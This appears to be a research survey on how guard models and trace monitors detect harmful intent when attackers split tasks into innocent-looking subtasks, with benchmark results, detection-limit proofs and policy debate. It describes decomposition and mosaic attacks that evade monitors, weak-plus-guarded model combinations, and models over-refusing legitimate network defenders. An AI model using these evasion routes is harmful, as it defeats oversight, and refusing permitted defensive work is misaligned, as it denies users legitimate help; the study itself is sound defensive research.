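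A further test helps to separate models that misread the user's intent from models that read it correctly but fail to act on it. The researchers took prompts that had already jailbroken the untrained models and added the trained models' descriptions of that intent. GPT-4.1-mini then resisted nearly all of them, and Llama 3.1 8B resisted many more than before. These two models had mostly failed because they missed the harmful request. Qwen improved much less, probably because its safety training was weaker.

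This training works because every disguised prompt was made from a plain request, which is its correct reading. The benchmarks for Intention Analysis and SENTINEL are built in much the same way. They can measure how often a method misses an intent that is present in the text, but not what it does when the text contains no evidence of the intent.

The job fraud is such a case. Suppose an honest engineer and a fraudster with an invented identity send identical messages, each containing a job advertisement, a short work history and a request for a cover letter. Asked for the essential intention, a model would infer that the user wants to apply for the job, which is true of both. SENTINEL would match the letter to the request and find nothing harmful in either. More training can't help, because the same text would appear in the training data with two different labels.

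As in the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule, identical wording leaves a defense with only the base rate, the share of such requests that are harmful, and a short statistical proof confirms that it can't do better. Let P be that rate, H the harm the letter would do in a fraudster's hands and B its benefit to an honest applicant. Refusing is then worthwhile only if

> P × H > (1 − P) × B.

If one request in 10,000 is fraudulent, refusing them all is justified only if a fraudster's letter does more than 9,999 times as much harm as an honest one does good. For some questions about nerve agents, a company might refuse that many honest users to stop one dangerous one, but doing so for cover letters would be absurd.

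Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, reason similarly about hacking requests. They argue that a user's true intent "cannot be reliably deduced in general" from the request alone, so they ask experts how often legitimate users would make such a request and treat rarity as a sign of possible misuse. They also advise against relying on a user's stated purpose. In one example, three leading models refused a request, then carried out the identical actions when the request had a different introduction.

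Even when the text doesn't reveal the user's intent, a filter can block malicious requests by blocking every request that looks like them. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) reports that a filter given only the query blocked many such requests, but didn't measure how many harmless ones it would also block.

### Refusing people who sound like attackers

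Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) measured how often models refuse to help people who defend computer networks in *Defensive Refusal Bias*. They collected 2,390 prompts from a US student competition in which teams protect live systems against professional attackers. All the prompts had a legitimate purpose, yet three models from 2024 refused or evaded 12.2% of them. The rate was 34% for malware analysis and 44% for system hardening, which means closing off weaknesses before an attacker can use them.

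Models refused 30.5% of prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2% of the rest. But single words explain only part of the pattern. Campbell and colleagues trained a program to predict refusals from a numerical summary of each prompt's meaning, with an AUC of 0.83. Using only the offensive terms and claims of authorisation, the AUC was 0.57. The models seem to have refused prompts whose overall meaning was close to that of harmful ones.

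The models refused 21.8% of prompts in which students claimed permission by mentioning the competition or the defending team, and 11.6% of prompts that didn't mention either. The rates imply that fewer than 150 prompts made such a claim, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But when the researchers removed the claims from those prompts, refusals fell to 13.7%, which suggests that the claims themselves caused some of the refusals. The researchers suspect that models have learned to associate claims of authorisation with jailbreaks. Anyone can type such a claim, so it should count for little in the user's favour, but it should count against the user only if attackers make it more often than honest people do.

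Reasoning about intent can increase or reduce refusals of harmless requests. Yeo and colleagues tested models on 250 harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as one from a student who wants to "smash" an exam. Intention Analysis increased refusals, which they attribute to its repeated safety reminders. Their own training reduced refusals on Llama and GPT-4.1-mini because it had taught the models to state harmless intentions as well as harmful ones. Although these questions are easy to misread, their innocent meaning is present in the text.

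*IntentionReasoner* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained a separate guard model to consider both innocent and harmful readings of a query and give it one of four labels. The guard refuses queries it labels completely harmful and rewrites borderline ones to remove the risky part. The largest version reportedly let through 1.2% of harmful queries and refused none of the harmless ones, while a rival guard of similar size had rates of 6.6% and 18.4%. The comparison favours IntentionReasoner because the rival made an error whenever it labelled a harmless query unsafe, but IntentionReasoner made one only if it refused outright. If it wrongly labelled a harmless query borderline and rewrote it, that counted as a success, whether or not the user still got what they had asked for.

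Campbell and colleagues want future safeguards to analyse intent and use more of the conversation, but their own data consist of single prompts. A student's earlier messages might include the competition's rules or logs from the attack in progress, which are harder to fake than a sentence claiming permission.

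## What do monitors gain by following a whole conversation or agent run?

A trace monitor reads messages as they accumulate, and earlier ones might show whether a request comes from a student defending a network or from an attacker. The model doing the work has the same record in its context, but it must also produce the next answer, while the monitor only has to judge the requests and actions as a whole.

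### View, cadence and score

Pramod and colleagues describe a trace monitor by the view V and scoring function f introduced earlier, and by its cadence C(τ), the set of messages at which it produces a score. For example, a monitor that scores only the agent's messages can't flag a user's request. At each scored message t, f turns the view into a suspicion score σₜ, which runs from 1 to 10 in their experiments. The view might be the latest message, everything so far, or only the user's messages and the tool results.

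The monitor first raises a flag at

> t*(θ) = the smallest t in C(τ) with σₜ ≥ θ,

and t* is infinite if no score reaches the threshold θ. Suppose a monitor gives messages 2, 4, 6 and 8 of a run scores of 2, 3, 7 and 9. With a threshold of 7 it flags message 6, and with a threshold of 8 it flags message 8. If the agent sends stolen data at message 7, only the lower threshold prevents the theft.

A wide view helps because weak evidence multiplies. Write mₜ for message t and τₜ₋₁ for everything before it. The fraction in Bayes' rule then splits into one factor per message:

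> P(τ | h) / P(τ | not h) = the product over all t of P(mₜ | τₜ₋₁, h) / P(mₜ | τₜ₋₁, not h).

Suppose a user makes five requests, and among people who have made the same earlier requests, those with a particular harmful goal are three times as likely to make each next one as those without it. One such request is weak evidence, but all five multiply the odds that the user has that goal by 3⁵ = 243, which raises a chance of one in 10,000 to about one in 42. A monitor that reads one message at a time can't combine the evidence from all five.

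The attacks in the benchmark suit a monitor that can follow the whole conversation or agent run. Pramod and colleagues expect someone who splits up a harmful goal h to aim for messages that reveal almost nothing about h on their own, so P(h | mₜ) is close to 0, but make it nearly certain when combined with the earlier steps, so P(h | τₜ₋₁, mₜ) approaches 1. Their definition of a decomposition attack doesn't guarantee the second condition, which is a form of the intent-in-context assumption.

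The benchmark also makes the full trace available to every monitor, and some use less of it only because the researchers chose to limit their view. The results can therefore show how well a monitor interprets evidence it can access, but not what happens when some of the evidence is in another session.

### When a run becomes harmful

Most tests of monitors measure only whether a flag appears somewhere in a harmful run. Timing matters too, because nobody can take back data that an agent has already sent to a thief. Pramod and colleagues therefore mark a harm window in each harmful run and credit a monitor only if its first flag falls inside that window.

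One of their traces has 72 messages, numbered from 0, in which a user leads an agent through an attack on an invented company. The agent looks up the staff portal and, at message 14, drafts an email meant to trick employees into revealing their passwords. At message 25 it commits to sending the email. It collects the replies and logs in as an employee at message 51. At message 67 it announces that it will mail a summary of the company's finances to the attacker, and it does so at message 68.

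Three points define the window. The evidence onset E is the first message in which the agent commits to an action that is harmful in itself. Here it is message 25, since a draft harms nobody until someone sends it. The goal onset O is the first message in which the agent commits to the overall goal, here message 67. The execution onset O_exec is the first tool call from then on, here message 68. The harm window is

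> W = [E, O_exec] = [25, 68].

A first flag at message 25 or 67 receives credit, while one at message 14 is too early and one at message 71 is too late. This window is unusually wide. It spans 44 messages, while the median for decomposition attacks is 10.

The monitor's objective is then to

> maximise P(t* ∈ W | harmful run), subject to P(t* < ∞ | harmless run) ≤ α.

A monitor should flag as many harmful runs as possible at the right time, while flagging at most a share α of harmless runs at any point. Pramod and colleagues set α to 10%.

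### What the wider view catches

The full benchmark has about 6,200 traces, some of which test prompt injection, where instructions hidden in a tool's output hijack the agent. The main decomposition set has 1,165 traces, 582 of them harmful. The harmful tasks come from an earlier dataset that splits each task into three to thirteen sub-requests. Another 582 traces repeat the same attacks with harmless requests from other tasks mixed in. Gemma 4 26B-A4B, an openly available model, generated the agent's side of every conversation and simulated the tool results.

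The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations, of which 14 were ways of prompting a general language model and three were set-ups of ready-made guard models. The table shows five of the prompted monitors, all running on Gemma. The last two columns use whichever threshold gave the best result within the 10% limit.

| What the monitor reads | What it rates | AUC | Harmful runs flagged | First flag inside the harm window |
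|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | The agent's action | 0.904 | 78% | 33% |
| Everything so far | The agent's current action | 0.952 | 94% | 43% |
| Everything so far | The overall intention of the tasks | 0.960 | 96% | 17% |
| User messages and tool results so far | The chance of a harmful goal | 0.945 | 94% | 14% |
| Quotes selected from everything so far | How suspicious the agent's behaviour is | 0.953 | 93% | 50% |

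The monitors in the first two rows rate the same thing at the same points and differ mainly in how much of the run they see. With Gemma, reading the whole run reduced the share of missed attacks from 22% to 6%. The monitor that rated the overall intention also had a higher AUC than the single-message monitor on all nine models that ran both, by 0.03 to 0.09. The highest AUC on decomposition attacks was about 0.97.

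The single-message monitor still caught most of the attacks because it read the agent's actions. No sub-request accomplishes the whole goal, but logging in with someone else's password looks suspicious even without context. A language model labelled the 1,164 harmful traces and found at least one concretely harmful action in 1,059 of them. In the trace described above, the attacker's email address contains the word "financehacker". These runs provide much stronger evidence than a cover letter and a set of interview answers would.

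Some of this evidence could be an artefact, since Gemma had been told the attacker's goal when it wrote the agent's messages. To check, Pramod and colleagues had it rewrite 50 harmful runs without that information. The monitor that rated overall intention flagged 42 of the originals and 40 of the rewritten versions, so telling Gemma the goal had made little difference. The test can't rule out other unrealistic clues in the conversations.

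Mixing in harmless requests also had little effect. The share of attacks the monitors caught fell by 1 to 5 percentage points, and AUC changed by at most 0.012. In theory, a request that attackers and honest users make equally often contributes a factor of 1 to the product above, so it shouldn't hide anything. But the benchmark is only a mild test of this, because the researchers inserted a harmless request into about half the gaps between harmful ones. An attack with seven sub-requests would gain about three harmless ones. The mixed traces are also short, averaging about 1,800 tokens of generated text.

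The 10% limit is a bigger reason for caution. When Pramod and colleagues tried a limit of 2%, five of the six combinations of main monitor and attack type on Gemma had no usable threshold. More than 2% of harmless runs had received the highest possible score, so even the strictest threshold flagged too many. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a similar problem with coarse scores. As a whole-run monitor, it flagged about 14% of harmless runs at a threshold of 9 and none at 10, where it caught only 55% of the attacks. The test included fewer than 150 harmless runs, too few to show that the monitor would meet the limits a large service needs.

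### Why the flags come early

All the monitors were poor at identifying when the harm occurred. Even the best one in the table put its first flag inside the window in only half of the harmful runs, and a second model, Qwen3.6 27B, did so in 54% at best. Almost all the misplaced flags were early.

To find out why, the researchers examined 21 early flags. Eighteen were on preparatory steps, such as drafting the deceptive email or searching for a target's login details. Two were on steps that were already harmful, which suggests the label was slightly late, and only one had no harmful content behind it. The low timing scores therefore exaggerate the problem. A security team would probably welcome a warning about a phishing email before anyone sent it.

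A monitor that flags preparation for harm can also flag people who do similar things for good reasons. Many companies send fake phishing emails to train their staff, and an agent helping with this would also write a deceptive message and set up an account to send it from. The benchmark's harmless runs are ordinary multi-step tasks, so a 10% false-positive rate on them doesn't measure how often the monitor would interrupt such dual-use work.

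Some of the other early flags arose because the monitor that rated overall intention scored every message, so it often flagged the user's request just before the agent agreed to carry it out. Such a flag counts as early because E is always one of the agent's messages. When the researchers counted only the monitor's scores on the agent's messages, the share of first flags inside the window rose from 17% to 41%.

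The timing results also depend on how the threshold is chosen. The figures in the table use the threshold that worked best on the test traces, which a company wouldn't know in advance. When Pramod and colleagues set thresholds beforehand using 58 separate harmless runs, the whole-run monitor that rated actions fell from 43% to 21%, below the single-message monitor's 33%. On Qwen3.6 27B, the whole-run monitor stayed slightly ahead, at 40% against 36%. Following the whole run clearly helps to catch these attacks, but whether it improves timing is uncertain.

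The choice between rating overall intention and rating the agent's actions matters most when the agent refuses. The researchers copied the harmful runs but ended each copy with the agent declining the first harmful step. On nine of the ten models tested, the monitor that rated overall intention flagged between 82% and 99% of these copies. It usually scored the refusal above 8 out of 10, since an agent that declines because the tasks look like fraud adds to the evidence of fraud. Monitors that rated the agent's actions flagged between 28% and 48% in most cases, always because of earlier messages. These flags might help a company decide whether to review an account, but they use up reviewers' time on harm that the agent was about to prevent.

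### Dilution, computation and delay

As a record gets longer, the harmful part can become a smaller share of it. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested how this dilution affects detection by placing a harmful text inside increasing amounts of harmless material from Wikipedia. Across 15 guard-model settings, the share of harmful texts caught fell by an average of 50 percentage points as the total length grew from 256 words to about 32,000. The detection rate of WildGuard, an openly available guard model, fell from 86% to almost zero, while that of GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B fell only from 84% to 69%.

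Length alone caused a smaller part of the loss. Filling the same space with copies of the harmful text lowered the catch rate by 18 points, compared with 51 points for harmless text. In six of the guards, attention on the harmful passage (roughly, the weight those words get in the model's verdict) fell to between a third and a fifth of its earlier level. A monitor may therefore make little use of the evidence even when all of it is in the input.

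One remedy is to cut the record into chunks and check each chunk separately, which improved detection in the same study. This works because the harmful texts in the study were harmful on their own. But chunking can separate fragments that reveal harm only when compared. If a résumé for an invented engineer falls into one chunk and the reference from an invented manager falls into another, the monitor can't compare them and loses the benefit of the wider view.

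The monitor in the last row of the earlier table is meant to cover the whole record while removing most of the irrelevant text. One model call selects at least five suspicious quotes from the run so far, and another judges them together with the user's first message. This monitor had the best timing on Gemma, but on Qwen3.6 27B its AUC was 0.919, slightly below the single-message monitor's 0.923. The first call may also skip a fragment because it looks ordinary, and the second call then never receives it.

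A wide view also costs more to compute. A single-message monitor reads each message once. A monitor that rereads everything at every message reads the first message N times, the second N − 1 times and so on, where N is the number of messages. For a run of 30 messages with 50 tokens each, the totals are

> 50 × 30 = 1,500 tokens, against 50 × (1 + 2 + … + 30) = 23,250 tokens.

Following the whole run takes about 15 times as much computation here, and the ratio grows with the length of the run. A monitor can avoid some of this work by storing its computations on earlier messages, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does. Scoring less often would save more, but the monitor would have fewer chances to stop the agent.

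Using a smaller model also reduces compute. Even a model with 2 billion parameters kept an AUC of at least 0.90 on the main decomposition set when it read the whole run. Asking monitors to reason step by step at length before giving a score made them generate 38 to 113 times as much text, but it raised AUC by at most 0.036 on Gemma and lowered it slightly on Qwen3.6 27B.

The third drawback is delay, because a monitor that needs several clues has to wait for them. Late flags were rare in Pramod and colleagues' tests, at no more than 3% of harmful runs, but the 10% limit on false positives let the monitors use fairly low thresholds. Raising the threshold θ can never make the flag time t* earlier. If a company sets a stricter limit and raises θ to meet it, some flags will come later, perhaps after the harm, and others won't come at all.

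Better engineering can remove only part of this delay. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) describes TACIT, a detector that reads a language model's internal states rather than the text. Each state depends only on what came before it, so TACIT can score a run in progress, and the score at any point is the same as if the run had ended there. Detection no longer has to wait for the run to end, but it still has to wait until the attacker does something revealing.

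### Subtasks in separate conversations

DecompBench, the benchmark by Kothamasu and colleagues, splits each attack into three to nine subtasks set in a simulated workplace. The researchers wrote 101 attack templates, for crimes such as stealing a database or falsifying an audit trail, and expanded them into 253 tasks. The agent receives the subtasks in order, but the researchers clear its conversation history after each one, so it can continue earlier work only through changes it has made in the workplace, such as a file saved during a previous subtask.

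As the first section described, guard models labelled about 97% of these DecompBench subtasks benign when they read them one at a time. A person who checked 150 of the subtasks agreed with the guards on between 95% and 99% of them, so the labels weren't simply mistakes by weak classifiers. Pramod and colleagues also tested two of the guards, Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard, as monitors that read the whole conversation up to the agent's current message. They flagged 83% and 69% of harmful runs, respectively, at the 10% limit. The two benchmarks use different attacks, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that the guards did badly on DecompBench mainly because single subtasks gave them too little evidence.

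Kothamasu and colleagues gave seven agents each task twice, once as a whole and once in pieces. They counted a task as refused if the agent declined any part of it, and as completed only if it passed every check.

| Agent | Refused, whole → split (%) | Completed, whole → split (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3 → 5.7 | 0 → 68.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4 → 6.2 | 0 → 68.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8 → 1.8 | 15.7 → 32.0 |
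| GPT-5 | 92.9 → 9.1 | 0 → 64.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7 → 16.6 | 0 → 48.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4 → 14.6 | 0 → 42.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7 → 5.5 | 2.8 → 53.0 |

Six of the seven agents refused around nine in ten of the whole tasks but at most one in six of the split ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 refused the most split tasks, but this explains only a small part of why they completed fewer of them than the other closed models. Refusals accounted for about a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures and a quarter of Opus 5's. In the other failures, the agents attempted the task but made mistakes.

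Splitting a task may also make it easier to carry out. Qwen3-Coder-30B left about 60% of the unsplit tasks unfinished without refusing them, so refusals weren't its main obstacle. But clearing the history creates new chances for error. In one failed attack, the agent misread a reply and passed on the wrong value, which made every later step useless.

As a control, the researchers gave the whole tasks to a small Llama model modified to remove its refusals. It refused none of them but completed none, which shows that willingness to help isn't enough. But they didn't give this model the split tasks, so the experiment can't show how much a stronger agent helps an attacker who already has the subtasks.

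DecompBench doesn't test a monitor that follows all the subtasks of an attack. A monitor confined to one conversation would see only one subtask and the agent's work on it, even if it followed the whole conversation. If such traces look the same whether or not the goal is harmful, the monitor can't do better than chance, as *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) proves. This is the same limit it faces with identical cover letters.

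The same problem can arise when one agent coordinates several others. Pramod and colleagues point out that if the coordinator sends each sub-request to a different agent, a monitor that reads only one agent's trace is limited in much the same way as one that reads only one message. They recommend monitoring the coordinator's trace because it contains every sub-request. The defender can do this only if it controls the coordinator.

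## Why does a plan kept outside every context defeat these defenses?

When a person coordinates a task across separate contexts, the defender has no coordinator's trace to monitor. Each context contains only a fragment of the task, while the person keeps the plan for what the fragments are for and how they fit together outside all of them. A defense that reads one context at a time can therefore catch the person only if a fragment looks suspicious by itself.

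### Mosaic prompts

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, put this argument in general form. They describe a filter as a rule that checks one text at a time, passes any text in a permitted set and replaces everything else, for instance with a refusal. They then write a harmful text w as

> w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ),

where e₁ to eₙ are its parts and S is the structure that combines them. Every part can belong to the permitted set even though w doesn't. A user who knows S can therefore request the parts in separate contexts and build w afterwards. Glukhov and colleagues call these requests mosaic prompts. The filter can judge every part correctly and still fail to prevent the harm, because neither w nor S ever reaches it.

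Their main example is a keylogger, a program that secretly records what someone types. They split the attack into a routine business email and two short pieces of code and suggest that a model would probably supply all three. In the job fraud, the parts are cover letters and interview answers, and S includes the fact that the applicant doesn't exist.

Glukhov and colleagues found a precedent in the fiction of Isaac Asimov, whose robots obey a law against harming people. Several robots each perform a step that seems innocent to them, and together the steps poison someone. No robot malfunctions, so making them follow the law more strictly wouldn't prevent the death. Each robot would need to know what the others had done, or what the person giving the orders wanted.

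Glukhov and colleagues also argue that no filter can decide in general what a program will do, or recognise a harmful answer that the model has encrypted. Those results concern harmful content hidden in the text, but S is not in the text.

The mosaic argument applies to exchange classifiers, intent analysis and trace monitors alike, because none of the text they read contains S. Glukhov and colleagues did not analyze methods that read a model's internal states, but these have the same limitation. The model computes its activations from the text in its context, so a probe can't recover a plan from them if the text gives no clue to it.

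*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by some of the same researchers, distinguishes "security adversaries" from "inferential adversaries". A security adversary tries to force the model to produce a forbidden output. An inferential adversary wants to learn the answer to a harmful question and can succeed by combining permitted answers. A model that resists every jailbreak could therefore still help an inferential adversary. To stop both, the paper proposes limiting how much information answers reveal about a dangerous subject, which also makes the model less useful to honest people.

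### The limit on any detector

If honest and malicious users send identical text, as with the cover letters, any detector must flag both groups at the same rate.

Usually the two groups differ a little. Total variation, written d, measures by how much:

> d = ½ × Σ |P(V | h) − P(V | not h)|,

where the sum runs over every text the defense might read. It is 0 if the two groups send each text equally often, and 1 if they never send the same text. Suppose a service receives only three kinds of request, in these invented proportions:

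| Request | Honest applicants | Fraudsters | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover letter | 60% | 55% | −5 |
| Interview answers | 39% | 34% | −5 |
| Excuse for staying off camera | 1% | 11% | +10 |

Ignoring the signs, the differences add up to 20 percentage points. Half of that is 10 points, so d = 0.1.

To find the best possible detector, subtract its false-positive rate from its detection rate, the share of malicious requests it flags. The result is the sum of the differences for the kinds of request it flags. That sum is largest when the detector flags only the requests with positive differences. The positive and negative differences cancel out, so the positive ones make up half the total, which is d. Therefore

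> detection rate ≤ false-positive rate + d.

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) gives an equivalent formula for detectors that try to tell AI-written text from human writing, and the mathematics is the same for any two groups. In the table, a detector that flags every request for an excuse catches 11% of fraudulent requests at a false-positive rate of 1%, which is exactly the limit.

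Now suppose a company handles a million requests, 100 of them malicious. If d is 0.1 and the company accepts a false-positive rate of 0.1%, then:

- the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of the 999,900 honest requests, or about 1,000;
- it catches at most 0.1% + 10% = 10.1% of the malicious requests, or about 10.

At best, about 10 of some 1,010 flags are correct, and 90 malicious requests get through. To catch half of the malicious requests, the company would have to falsely flag at least 40% of the honest ones, or about 400,000.

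Even 10 catches may be optimistic. With the proportions in the table, a detector limited to a 0.1% false-positive rate could flag only one in ten requests for an excuse, and would catch about 1% of the fraudulent requests. A detector comes close to the 10.1% limit only if about a tenth of malicious requests contain something that honest users almost never write.

Schnell (2026) stresses in *Who Wrote This?* that this ceiling comes from the evidence, not the classifier. More training data or a better algorithm can bring a detector closer to the ceiling but can't raise it. With d at 0.1, even the best detector would be wrong 45% of the time on a test with equal numbers of honest and malicious requests, compared with 50% for guessing. A detector could avoid all errors only if the two groups never wrote the same thing.

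Published results give some idea of how large d is. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derived a related limit on AUC:

> AUC ≤ ½ + d − d²/2.

For d = 0.1, the highest possible AUC is 0.595. In the 2025 study by Brown and colleagues, Llama Guard had an AUC of 0.60 on single subtasks, which requires a d of at least about 0.11. The true d could be higher, since a better classifier might have found more differences between the subtasks. In the tests by Pramod and colleagues, the best monitor caught 96% of harmful runs at a false-positive rate of 10%, which requires a d of at least 0.86. The two studies used different attacks, but the contrast fits the difference in how much the detectors could read.

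An attacker can also reduce d by choosing what to ask. Brown and colleagues found that splitting a harmful question into more subtasks made the subtasks look more like harmless questions.

The value of d also depends on which honest users the company compares with the attackers. Schnell points out that there is no single distribution of human writing, because a schoolchild, a novelist and a scientist working in a second language write differently. There is no typical honest user of a chat assistant either. Someone breaking into a network may send requests that differ greatly from everyday traffic but are nearly the same as those from a student defending a network.

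### When the combination gives the plan away

The limit depends on what the defense can see, so letting it see more can raise the limit. Fragments that reveal nothing individually can be distinctive together.

Suppose everyone makes two requests, each for a résumé or a reference. Among honest users, 49% ask for two résumés, perhaps for different jobs, 49% ask for two references, perhaps for former employees, and 2% ask for one of each. Every fraudster asks for one of each, to support an invented applicant. In both groups, half the requests are for résumés, so d is 0 for a defense that reads one request at a time. For a defense that links each person's two requests, d is 0.98.

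Even this detector couldn't justify automatic bans, because fraud is rare. With one fraudster in 10,000 users, only about one flag in 201 would be correct.

Linking also helps when each request contains only a little evidence. Chakraborty and colleagues study how to tell whether a social media account belongs to a person or a bot. One post may not be enough, but they show that as the number of independent posts grows, the total variation between the two sources approaches 1 exponentially fast, provided the sources differ at all.

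The table of job-fraud requests shows how much it can help to judge a person's requests together. Suppose each person makes 30 independent requests in the table's proportions, and the defense flags anyone who asks for an excuse at least three times. It would catch about 66% of fraudsters and flag about 0.3% of honest applicants. A defense that judged each request separately could catch only 11% of fraudulent requests at a false-positive rate of 1%.

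Real requests aren't independent, though. An honest applicant with a broken camera might ask for several excuses, and a fraudster who finds one that works may never need another. Fraudsters can also spread their requests over several accounts, so even a stateful defense may never link 30 requests to the same person.

In some cases, even perfect linking wouldn't help. Schnell notes that extra evidence can't make the best possible detector worse but may not make it better. If fraudsters ask only for cover letters and interview answers, in the same combinations as honest applicants, d remains 0 no matter how many requests the company links.

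Brown and colleagues cite a real attack in which the attacker's questions were not much more revealing together than separately. Before setting off a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, a man asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Someone who shoots as a hobby might ask all three questions. A company that linked them would have had slightly more reason for concern, but hardly enough to predict a bombing.

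### What the attacker still needs

The mosaic argument doesn't show that every harmful task is easy to divide. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it can require strong assumptions about the attacker and that researchers would have to assess the danger case by case.

The attacker has to know S. Every useful model will write single letters, but a user who can arrange them into harmful instructions must already have the instructions, so the model adds nothing. A user who knows very little has to ask for larger and more specific pieces, which are more likely to reveal their purpose. Mosaic prompts are most dangerous when the user can work out how the parts fit together but lacks the expertise to produce them.

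Many would-be attackers can't work out the plan themselves. Someone who wants to break into a company may not know which steps an intrusion involves. If they ask a guarded model to plan it, their goal appears in a context where a defense can detect it. Glukhov and colleagues suggest that a user might sometimes learn the plan's structure from the model itself. This seems plausible when students also ask the same question, such as how a common type of malware works. A defense that linked this request with the attacker's other requests would still have some evidence.

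An attacker can also get the plan from a weaker model without safeguards. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, gave a weak model a harmful task and had it propose related but harmless tasks. A stronger, guarded model solved these, and the weak model used the solutions to attempt the original task. The attacker needed to know only the goal, because the weak model divided the work and assembled the results.

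Dividing a problem can take less knowledge than solving its parts. Brown and colleagues trained a weak model to write better subtasks, and its attacks became more successful even though it still couldn't answer the original questions alone. This weakens the objection that attackers lack the necessary knowledge, but only for certain tasks. Brown and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, and Jones and colleagues studied short digital tasks such as writing code, producing images and composing tweets. Neither study shows that a weak model could plan a months-long physical project.

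The parts must also be dual-use, meaning they have both legitimate and harmful purposes. The keylogger example only partly meets this condition. Honest programmers write code that records keystrokes, but far fewer of them need it than need a business email, so the request may already attract attention. The condition fails completely if a harmful project includes a step that almost no honest person needs. A company can then refuse that step to everyone without working out who is malicious, and few honest users will lose something they need.

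Jones and colleagues show that attackers can sometimes get around this requirement. Many harmful tasks combine difficult but harmless work with easy but malicious work, and only the difficult work needs the stronger, guarded model. In one experiment, they wanted a program with a deliberate security flaw. The guarded model wrote a secure version, and a weak model then added the flaw. Honest programmers also want secure programs, so the request to the guarded model contained no sign of the harmful goal. A defense at the guarded model can therefore detect such an attack only if at least one of the difficult steps looks unusual.

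The harmless parts must still be useful to the attacker. A model that isn't told the purpose of a subtask may use an unsuitable method or leave out a detail that the next step depends on. The attacker can reduce this risk by explaining more, but the explanation may reveal the plan. Jones and colleagues point out that an attacker who could produce the whole result alone would gain nothing from the combination.

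Finally, someone has to assemble the parts. A weak model may be able to merge a few answers or edit a program, but it can't do laboratory work. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that the hardest parts of making a biological weapon include obtaining the materials and growing cells without killing them or infecting oneself. A person who had collected every relevant answer would still face those problems.

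Attackers also have to avoid giving themselves away. The calculations with a small d assume that attackers' requests closely resemble honest ones, but the operators in OpenAI's job-fraud case asked for excuses to avoid video calls. A defense may still stop many careless attackers even if it can't stop a careful one.

### Whether safety is a property of the model

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more generally that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying how people will use it. An attacker can withhold the facts that make a request harmful, so developers can't leave decisions about misuse to the model.

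Narayanan and Kapoor's clearest example is phishing, in which a fraudulent message tricks someone into opening a harmful link or file. The email may say only that a project has an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment. The attachment makes the email malicious, but the model never receives it. They argue that a model would have to refuse to write emails at all in order to refuse all phishing emails.

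They make a similar argument about disinformation. A propagandist could ask a model that never writes anything false for accurate summaries of news stories, then add the misleading context. They cite research on social media which found that true but misleading content increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did. Here the attacker doesn't have to divide the task, because a single accurate summary may be enough.

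In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor apply the argument to a longer attack, in which someone researches employees, writes them personalised emails and uses the passwords they give away. They say the harmful combination exists only in the attacker's "orchestration code", the software that connects the steps, which is another form of Glukhov's S. They conclude that the main defenses should be where the attack arrives, such as email scanners, browser warnings and staff training. These can examine the attachment or website that the model never received, and they work equally well when a person wrote the email.

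Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful however they are used, and that models should refuse to produce them. They originally included non-consensual intimate images of adults, but corrected the essay after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person shown has consented. A developer can still have the model refuse all nude images, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider a reasonable tradeoff. The model has no more information about the user here than when it is asked to write an email, but refusing everyone blocks much less legitimate use.

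Cullen O'Keefe (2024) argues in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that developers need to decide case by case. Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions and ask only that the *primary* defenses be outside models, so his disagreement with them is partly about how common the exceptions are.

Supporters of safeguards in models also make the practical argument, described in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, that action during training and release can reduce the risks from many later uses at once. An email scanner, by contrast, protects only the organisations that install it. The essay nevertheless treats many of the criticisms of a model-centred approach as compelling, because harm often depends on how a model interacts with people and institutions.

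A further objection is that a safeguard can be worthwhile without providing certainty. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a model would have to refuse to help with any bioengineering for us to be *sure* it couldn't assist bioterrorists. But *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sets out how a developer could argue that its safeguards keep risk below a specified level. Anthropic's exchange classifiers made it harder to get detailed answers about weapons while flagging about 0.05% of traffic, so a company doesn't have to choose between blocking nothing and refusing all biology. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, saying that safety training can create friction for casual attackers.

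An attacker gains nothing by hiding a plan from a model that can't perform any of the difficult steps. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, includes an "inability" argument, in which a developer shows that a model isn't capable enough to enable a particular severe harm. This is a strong case for calling safety a property of the model. But the developer would have to test the individual steps as well as the whole task, because a model that fails at the whole task may still supply the one part an attacker can't get elsewhere.

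Developers could also give the model some of the context it lacks. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that extensive personal information about users would help a model judge their intentions. They oppose providing it because that would violate the security principle of least privilege, under which a system gets only the access it needs, and would expose more data to theft. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) favours outside checks such as institutional affiliation, because attackers can easily make up what they write about themselves.

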